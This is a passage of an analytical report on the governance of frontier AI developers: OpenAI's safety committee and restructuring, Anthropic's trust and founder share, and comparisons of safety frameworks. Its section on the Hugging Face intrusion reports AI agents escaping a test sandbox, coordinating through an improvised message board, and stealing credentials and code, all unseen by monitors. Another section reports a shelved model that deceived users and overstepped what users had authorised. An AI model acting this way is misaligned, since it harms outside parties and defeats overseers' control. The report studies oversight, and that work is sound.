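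A week earlier, the four tests would have shown little wrong with the board except that it was poorly informed. The tests cover who has the legal power to remove a director, but not the power of nearly all the staff to force one out in a weekend when a rich company has offered them jobs.

### Was competition to blame?

Another explanation is that the directors mishandled the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If mishandling was the problem, the directors might have prevailed by documenting their case, speaking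 to Microsoft in advance and giving staff examples of their concerns. But OpenAI did not publish the full review, and the board that commissioned it was already working with Altman.

Toner defends the board's secrecy. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she explained that the directors told almost nobody because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. By her account, the board was poorly prepared partly because it depended on Altman and could hardly investigate him without using people who reported to him. She thought that many employees backed him because they believed the company would otherwise collapse, and that some feared retaliation.

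The same month, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that OpenAI's experience had convinced them that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reports that a former safety employee, an expert on nonprofits and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman each suggested in testimony at a 2026 trial that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. The former directors have an interest in defending their own conduct, and Elon Musk, whose lawyers argued at the trial that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, runs a competing company.

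The two explanations are compatible. Better preparation could have made fewer employees want to leave, but their threat to do so was credible because a company with enough money and computers had offered to hire all of them. If a hospital's board dismissed a popular director without explanation, the nurses might be just as angry, but another hospital would rarely offer to hire them all within days. Many employees also owned shares that they expected to sell soon, and they would have lost a lot of money if the board had won and the company had collapsed.

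The episode is weaker evidence about how a company would respond to a veto over releases. The directors had removed a popular leader, not held back a model for a month, and employees might accept a delay that left Altman in charge and their shares intact. A committee that can delay a release but doesn't choose the chief executive has a less drastic power, which may be easier to use.

### The Safety and Security Committee

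OpenAI announced such a committee on May 28, 2024, but at first it could not delay anything. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led research on keeping very capable AI under human control, had just left the company. Fortune (2024) quotes Leike's public complaint that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities.

The first members of the Safety and Security Committee were Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and were responsible only for "making recommendations to the full Board". Altman would help advise a board he sat on about how to check his own decisions. A purely advisory committee of outsiders could at least have deliberated without him, even if he could have dismissed them at will.

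After the 90 days, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 16, 2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* lists D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, as the other members.

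The committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI (2025) confirmed the power to delay in a progress report on its voluntary commitments. No law or regulator had required this power, but the company granted it after prominent resignations and months of criticism, whereas its 2019 decision was unprompted.

This committee could block releases, but it was less independent in who appointed its members and who could abolish it. The full board, which included Altman, appointed the members and could ordinarily take back any authority it had delegated to them. Altman could not have done either alone, but he needed only a majority of his fellow directors, and nobody outside OpenAI had to agree or be told.

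### The bargain with Delaware and California

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would have become a rich charity with shares in the company but no control over it. Investors wanted a more ordinary company, and Altman's dismissal and return in 2023 had given them a reason. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, those events started the effort to restructure.

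OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object to its plan. Both supervise charities and can go to court to protect charities' assets. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Taylor later acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussions with the two states. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had "secured concessions" and would not oppose the revised plan in court.

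OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest.

The Foundation's 26% stake would not normally be enough to control the company, but the Foundation also holds a special class of shares, called Class N, that gives it control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the holder of these shares alone can appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Class N shares.

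The memorandum also requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests, but on these questions OpenAI's directors must disregard those interests. They therefore lose the usual legal excuse for releasing a dangerous model, which is that they weighed the danger against the profit. But they still judge for themselves what the mission requires, and they may honestly believe that it requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

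The Safety and Security Committee is now a committee of the Foundation. Under the memorandum, it can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. An approval right would be stronger than a power to delay, but OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which actions need the committee's approval.

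As chair, Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about AI safety. This prevents management from telling the company's board about a danger without telling him, but it does not help him if management tells neither board.

The Foundation can ask the company for staff and other resources free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore give the committee its own investigators, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, found no public evidence that it had done so by September 2026. The committee's members were part-time directors, and the Foundation had no chief executive.

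The committee is supposed to check the company, but its weakest point is still that the people who run the company choose its members. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman was on both. David Vélez and Robin Vince, two new directors on both boards, led companies that were significant customers of OpenAI.

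The attorneys general had anticipated some of this. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation must have at least two directors within a year, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board. On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. His appointment would meet the condition if he stays off the company's board, though two separate directors would still be a small minority of the Foundation's board.

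The committee has become harder to abolish. Before 2025, OpenAI's directors could have dissolved it without telling anyone. Now the Foundation must notify California before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken the Class N shares, change the company's mission or hand control of the company to someone else. Neither side can end the memorandum alone. The attorney general can't veto these changes under the memorandum, but he can examine them. Both states also reserved the right to go to court, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes.

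OpenAI created the committee's veto voluntarily, but the states supplied much of what now protects it. OpenAI gave the committee power over releases in 2024, and the memorandum confirms that the committee "has and will continue to have" it. OpenAI also chose to restructure, but its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. It kept the nonprofit in control only after negotiating with two state authorities that could have taken it to court. In the same negotiation, it accepted the notice periods, the separate directors and the other conditions.

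Critics disagreed about how much the states had won. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

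### Musk's lawsuit and what it revealed

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls its competitor xAI, asked a court to reverse the 2025 restructuring. He had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. According to The Free Press Journal, he also wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal.

Musk lost on May 18, 2026, because he had sued too late. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) explains that the jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. One antitrust question remained unresolved, and Musk announced an appeal. The dismissal left OpenAI's new structure in place, but the court never decided whether the company had breached its duties as a charity.

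The trial produced some evidence against Weissman's view. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's sworn testimony about the delays is the best evidence so far that the committee uses its power, but he did not give enough detail to show how much they hurt OpenAI. If OpenAI accepted them without complaint, it may respect the committee's judgment, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that did the company little harm. The strongest test of the veto would be a case in which Altman strongly wanted to release a model and the committee refused, and there is no public record of one.

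Taylor, the chairman of both boards, described the Foundation differently in his testimony. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about who does safety research, so he may not have been describing the committee's role. Still, the description is odd, because the Foundation's committee can stop the company's releases.

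### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious incident of 2026 happened before any release, while OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased one, could hack computers. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet.

Not For Private Gain uses the company's disclosures, an independent investigation and press reports to reconstruct what followed. On May 12, the agents began to exchange messages on an improvised internal board. An OpenAI team noticed messages that month but did not understand their significance. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the hacking tests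 three days later.

The agents then escaped again. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The company had software that monitors what its models write as they reason, but had not run it on these evaluations.

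OpenAI's staff decided to continue the tests in June and to resume them in July. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings or had any part in these decisions. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed.

The committee might have had the authority to intervene, because its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, and its approval right extends to the company's actions on safety and security. But staff would less naturally bring a weeks-long test to a committee for approval than a product launch. Someone on the staff would have had to recognize the danger and report it, and the staff had concluded that they did not need to stop. A part-time committee with no investigators of its own could hardly have discovered the problem independently.

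### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI slowed down twice in the following months. In August, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might reach "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and it paused some training and testing. On August 18, it announced further steps to slow training, along with new safeguards and a revision of the framework. Ten days later, it restarted its largest training run.

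The framework was supposed to settle in advance what OpenAI would do at this point. But the framework, last updated in April 2025, listed no safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had to write the rules while deciding how to apply them to a valuable model, which is when a company is most tempted to make them lenient.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were slowing some of their work but that "neither is stopping." In September, OpenAI also halted training of some of its most advanced models after further security problems, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

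OpenAI announced both pauses as its own decisions. Because it has not said whether the committee demanded them, approved them or was only told about them, the pauses count as self-restraint.

Between the pauses, OpenAI released Astra. Sizov (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, writes that the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably approved this one. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's questions about his view of them.

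Christiano joined the committee less than a week after the release began. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. OpenAI probably would not have chosen him if it wanted a docile committee. He also asks the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee can't yet meet that standard because it publishes so little about what it does.

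### The shelved release

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized and telling them what it had done. The Greek outlet Reporter.gr, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model also deceived users more often than its predecessor and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

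The committee exists for decisions like this one, but its role here is unknown. Jain described the decision as the company's own, and the news reports do not mention the committee. The committee may have refused consent, or managers may have dropped the model before asking for it, perhaps because they expected a refusal. If they did expect one, the veto affected the decision without being used.

The decision put OpenAI at some commercial disadvantage. It came a day before the company's annual conference for software developers, whose business OpenAI and Anthropic compete for, and the new model was better than its predecessor at completing long tasks without help. But OpenAI had introduced two other models the week before and was about to release more, so it was still competing. Competition evidently did not prevent OpenAI from being cautious in this case, though the caution was partly a response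 to a formal investigation of the company that California had opened that month.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the company and the Foundation in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it misled the public about its precautions. The Vanguard USA reports that the claims rest on California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws and that no court has yet tested them.

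Bonta blames OpenAI's priorities as well as a faulty sandbox for the attack on Hugging Face. He calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiry by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily edited documents.

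These remain one side's allegations. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) carries his statement that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organizations during tests. That weakens any claim that OpenAI's culture alone explains such accidents, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

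A trial could reveal what the committee knew before July and whether anyone asked for its consent. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he challenges. He also wants the court to order the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. That order would legally limit testing inside the company, where the committee's authority has been least visible.

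## How much control does Anthropic's trust hold?

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Two years later they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to elect some of the directors. The trustees can now elect four of the seven directors. But when Anthropic went public in November 2026, the founders took a majority of the votes on almost everything else that shareholders decide. With the employees' support, the founders can apparently overrule the trustees as well.

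### The design of 2023

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but it wanted more than that legal form provides. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form does not make directors accountable to the public for how they weigh the public's interests.

Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, for the trust to hold. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the aim as committing the company to safety while letting investors make a profit. The trustees could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That would rise to two and then to three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones. No authority had demanded the trust, and Anthropic was not reacting to the dismissal of Altman by OpenAI's board, which happened three weeks after the article appeared.

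An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee for neglecting their interests. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which the trustees manage for a stated aim, so nobody has a beneficiary's right to sue. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The people who can sue the trustees are therefore the ones whose plans the trustees might oppose.

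The trust has five seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This prevents the chief executive from dismissing them for an unwelcome decision. But because the terms are short, a trustee who falls out with the other four can soon lose the seat.

By October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice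 of California's Supreme Court whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer a member.

None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Trustees can elect good directors without being engineers, but they may struggle to tell whether those directors are asking managers the right questions about a model.

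In May 2025 the trustees used their power to appoint directors to put Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, on Anthropic's board. Shah cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's challenges for society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings had run a large company for over 25 years and had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. An investor might well have chosen him too, so the appointment doesn't show whether the trustees would elect someone investors or founders disliked.

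### Could shareholders overrule the trustees?

An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust, change it or abolish it. Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders opposed.

In a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, Anthropic acknowledged "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trustees gained seats. Anthropic also sometimes called the trust an experiment, and an experiment needs a way to end if it goes wrong. Five trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or pursue their own aims.

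Whether the provisions are only a failsafe depends on how many shareholders have to agree. The critic obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware and found some of the voting thresholds. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from November 2024 a change needed either 85% of the shareholders' votes or a combination that included 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The 85% threshold is hard to reach, since any group with more than 15% of the votes can block it. But the second route already gave the founders a special role in overruling the trustees, two years before the company went public.

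The charter reassured the critic only slightly, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concludes that the earlier concerns all still stand in some form. Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026. In this version, loops found nothing that lets other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock requires the trustees' consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. So loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without the trustees' consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote in early October. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished at the time, might have restricted whom the trustees could elect.

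### The founders' share

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement. Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft of one on June 1, 2026, published the statement on October 26, and amended it on November 2, mainly to fill in financial figures, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

The drafts changed who would control the company. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, compares them and finds that the first gave the founders no special shares. A later draft gave them Class F shares, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Journalists had learned of the Class F shares by late September.

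Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
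| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's Class N should not be confused with the OpenAI Foundation's shares of the same name, which carry control of OpenAI.

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote, unlike the super-voting shares that founders usually hold, which lose influence as the founder sells them or the company issues more stock. Each founder also owns roughly 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep the controlling vote.

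According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast the Class F share's votes, regardless of how many other shares they own. Four founders must agree to reach a decision, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, needs the support of at least three others. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Seven people cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, so this rule will matter mainly if somebody abstains or leaves.

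Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an initial public offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. The company told buyers in its filing for the offering that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

### Seven seats

In early October 2026, before the listing, three groups chose the board. According to loops, common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trustees had the other four seats and had filled three, with Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. No other seat was open to Liddell, so loops inferred that the trustees had chosen him.

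The listing gave the founders control of Razavi's seat, which used to belong to investors. Under the registration statement, the founders have 50.1% of the vote for every director the trustees don't choose, so they can fill all three of those seats. The trustees still choose a majority of the board, four of seven directors according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

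In its registration statement, Anthropic says the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" its four directors, and excludes their election from the matters on which Class F votes. The founders therefore ordinarily have no vote on the trustees' choices. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the most important may be the power to overrule the trust altogether.

The trustees have not always used their right to elect a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, one of their directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on October 7. For at least four months, the board had three directors elected by the trustees and three others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, but it was a bad time to leave a seat empty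 because Anthropic was settling how it would be governed as a public company.

### What the trustees can stop

Suppose the trustees come to believe that a new model is too dangerous to release, while the founders want to release it.

The trustees would first have to learn of the danger. Anthropic must notify them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or letting a majority of its shares change owners. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 reading of the charter, puts the notice period at five days for a sale of stock with at least half of the votes. These rules would alert the trustees to a takeover but not to an ordinary product launch, which transfers neither the model nor the company. The trustees would probably have to rely on directors or staff to tell them about a launch.

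Even if the trustees knew, they couldn't forbid the release or dismiss Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust acts by choosing directors. The trustees would have to persuade their four directors to vote for a delay. A director who disagreed could refuse, since directors must use their own judgment about the company's purpose. The trustees could then remove that director and elect someone else, but they would need a candidate willing to join a board during a fight with its chief executive.

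Four directors could vote to order a delay or replace Amodei. The founders' share wouldn't directly help him, because it carries no vote on those four seats. On paper, then, the trustees can win a dispute with the founders about a release. They can't do it quickly or quietly, which is a reason to expect them to save the power for an emergency. OpenAI's safety committee, in contrast, can simply ask for a delay, and its chair testified that it had done so twice.

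The members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. Both hold seats that belong to the trust, so the founders did not choose them. The committee's membership is therefore more independent than that of OpenAI's committee, where the company's own directors chose most of the members. But nothing in the Reuters report suggests that Anthropic's committee can stop a release. If it can only review risks and advise, delaying a release still requires a majority of the board.

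The founders have more influence over another committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee the nomination of new ones, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because it gave a trust run by outsiders the power to elect most of its board. It is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a top executive whom the rule would have excluded, on the nominating committee. The trustees can still elect whomever they like, and the audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors. But the trustees have other jobs, and they may come to rely on the nominating committee's suggestions.

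### Who can overrule them now

Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. That would explain why Class E exists. It gives employees a vote on a few questions, but no money and no say in ordinary matters, and Anthropic will cancel it at the same time as the founders' share.

Requiring the employees' agreement is a real limit on the founders. They can't quickly remove a difficult trustee's powers on their own, as a chief executive could with a committee she had created. They would have to persuade a large number of employees, many of whom joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. Some would probably side with the trustees if the dispute were about a dangerous model.

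But founders and employees are also the two groups that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote, so they had to threaten to leave. At Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading, the same two groups could win by a lawful vote. The employees would also have money at stake. Those who were not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, but most of the rest was locked up for as long as 180 days. If a dispute over a delayed model lowered the share price during those months, their holdings would lose value while they decided how to vote.

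The trustees' legal power is greatest when the founders and the staff disagree. If both want a model released, the trustees can hold it back only until the vote, unless they persuade enough employees before then. Even so, the founders might accept a delay, because a public vote to strip a safety body of its powers would embarrass a company that sells itself as careful.

The balance will change when the founders leave. If fewer than three of them remain, for 90 days in a row, in the company that holds Class F, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then cancels the founders' share and the employees' shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run Anthropic from then on, because the alliance that could overrule them will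 have lost its special votes.

Ordinary shareholders will gain votes at that point, and the company has prepared by arranging for the directors to split into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms and one group up for election each year. A hostile bidder would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board. KSL's report adds that even if someone who did not care about the mission gained control of the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

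However, the founders don't have to leave by any set date. All seven were still working together in 2026, and the transition would begin only after five of them had left. Frontier developers may face their most dangerous decisions about AI long before then.

### Does founder control protect the mission?

Anthropic argues that the founders' share is needed because somebody has to defend the mission against the stock market. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without the share, ordinary shareholders would have elected three directors and could have had a decisive say on a merger. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company also acknowledges the share will make an unwanted takeover harder.

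The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their motive to chase profits but doesn't remove it. A founder with 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80% of them. The reason for having trustees is that they hold no equity.

A stronger objection to this defense of founder control is that the trust already protected the mission from investors where it mattered most. Public shareholders could not have outvoted the trustees in choosing a majority of the board. The founders' share adds protection for the founders in decisions the trustees don't make. It also makes the trustees safer from outside investors, who can hardly assemble a supermajority against a holder with 50.1%. But it leaves the founders as the opponents the trustees have most reason to fear.

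A company also faces financial pressure that doesn't come through shareholder votes. By the time of the listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It had to pay almost $70 billion of that within a year, slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and had just raised more, so it could afford a delay of some months. A long pause would be harder to afford because the bills would keep coming while revenue stalled, and no class of shares would protect the founders from that pressure.

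The opposing view is that founder control is the concentration of power that the trust was supposed to check. The seven founders include Anthropic's chief executive and president, so when they vote Class F, the company's leaders are approving their own conduct. Anthropic warned investors in the filing that the interests of the founders and the trust might differ from those of other shareholders and from each other's.

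Dividing the vote among seven people helps a little, because they could outvote a reckless chief executive. Nobody can do that at a company where one person holds most of the votes. But the seven have worked together for years and share a strategy, so they would probably be wrong about the same things.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives some evidence on both views. In February, the company changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping the implied commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Under the powers described in 2023, the trustees had no veto of their own over the policy. They could have resisted through the directors they had elected, but there is no public sign that they did. Perhaps they accepted the company's argument that competitors would carry on regardless.

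When Anthropic gave up its promise in February, the founders' share didn't exist yet and there were no public shareholders to protect the mission from, so neither could have caused the change. Anthropic described pressure from rival developers, and a company can lose customers to a rival however its shares are divided. If that competition was enough to make Anthropic give up its promise, the founders' new votes would not have prevented it.

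Events in the summer of 2026 give more support to the founders' defenders. Anthropic slowed some of its work after its models had broken into outside organizations during tests, while it was preparing the largest share offering in history and bad news was especially damaging financially. There is again no public sign that the trustees or their directors demanded the slowdown, so as far as outsiders can tell, it was self-restraint. It suggests that the founders sometimes put safety ahead of money, but it doesn't show what would happen if they were unwilling to.

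The creation of the founders' share is the most direct test of the trustees, since it affected their position. Anthropic drafted it between June and September, while one of the trustees' four board seats was empty. Under Delaware law, the board must normally approve a change to the charter before shareholders vote on it. The three directors whom the trustees hadn't elected could not have formed a majority alone, and Dario Amodei had an obvious conflict of interest if the vote was tied. At least one of the trust's directors therefore probably voted for the share. They may have seen it as protection against investors, or as a concession to keep the founders content. Either way, the trust, which exists to check the company's leaders, seems to have let them acquire a majority of the general vote.

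On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would train and release its systems only as fast as safety allowed, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, in which Anthropic commits to admitting embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access to its unreleased models) but wants any slowdown in frontier development to be industry-wide. If Amodei broke his promise, the trustees' four directors could overrule him, though the trustees would not know until then whether the staff supported them.

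## What have Google, Meta, xAI and other developers done?

Unlike OpenAI, which has a safety committee, and Anthropic, which has a trust, most frontier developers leave decisions about their models to executives. Google and Meta have both experimented with outside bodies, but neither is known to have given one a veto over an AI model.

### Twelve safety frameworks compared

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published by then against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover how a company identifies and reduces risks, decides which ones are acceptable, and governs the whole process.

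A researcher scored each company on each criterion, from 0% if its framework didn't mention the subject to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Two colleagues then checked the scores for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

The median company scored 20% on governance. A company that copied the best governance provision on each point from the other eleven would have scored 75%, a wider gap than in any other part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies have not adopted practices that already exist, since banks and nuclear operators have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors. A company can set up a committee without the new methods that measuring an AI model's risk may require.

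Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% on having a board committee responsible for AI risk, and both scored 90%. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to independent internal audit, though it's unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff followed the procedure.

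The companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of them scored at least 50% on this. But a company can score well by stating clearly that its own leaders decide, which doesn't divide control. Anthropic's framework gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy.

The score for management risk committees has the same problem. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, earned 90% for a "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of its own senior staff. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.

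Companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. This might mean the leaders could easily promise more. Stelling and colleagues also consider the possibility that companies further from the frontier are under less pressure to keep their promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish. For example, a company gives up little by accepting a veto over its releases if its rivals don't fear any of them.

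All these scores measure what companies have written, not what they do. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its model Grok 4 without the document in which developers usually report them. A company may also do more than it writes down. Anthropic scored only 25% for board oversight because its May 2025 policy named no risk committee, but its board had one by the time the company went public.

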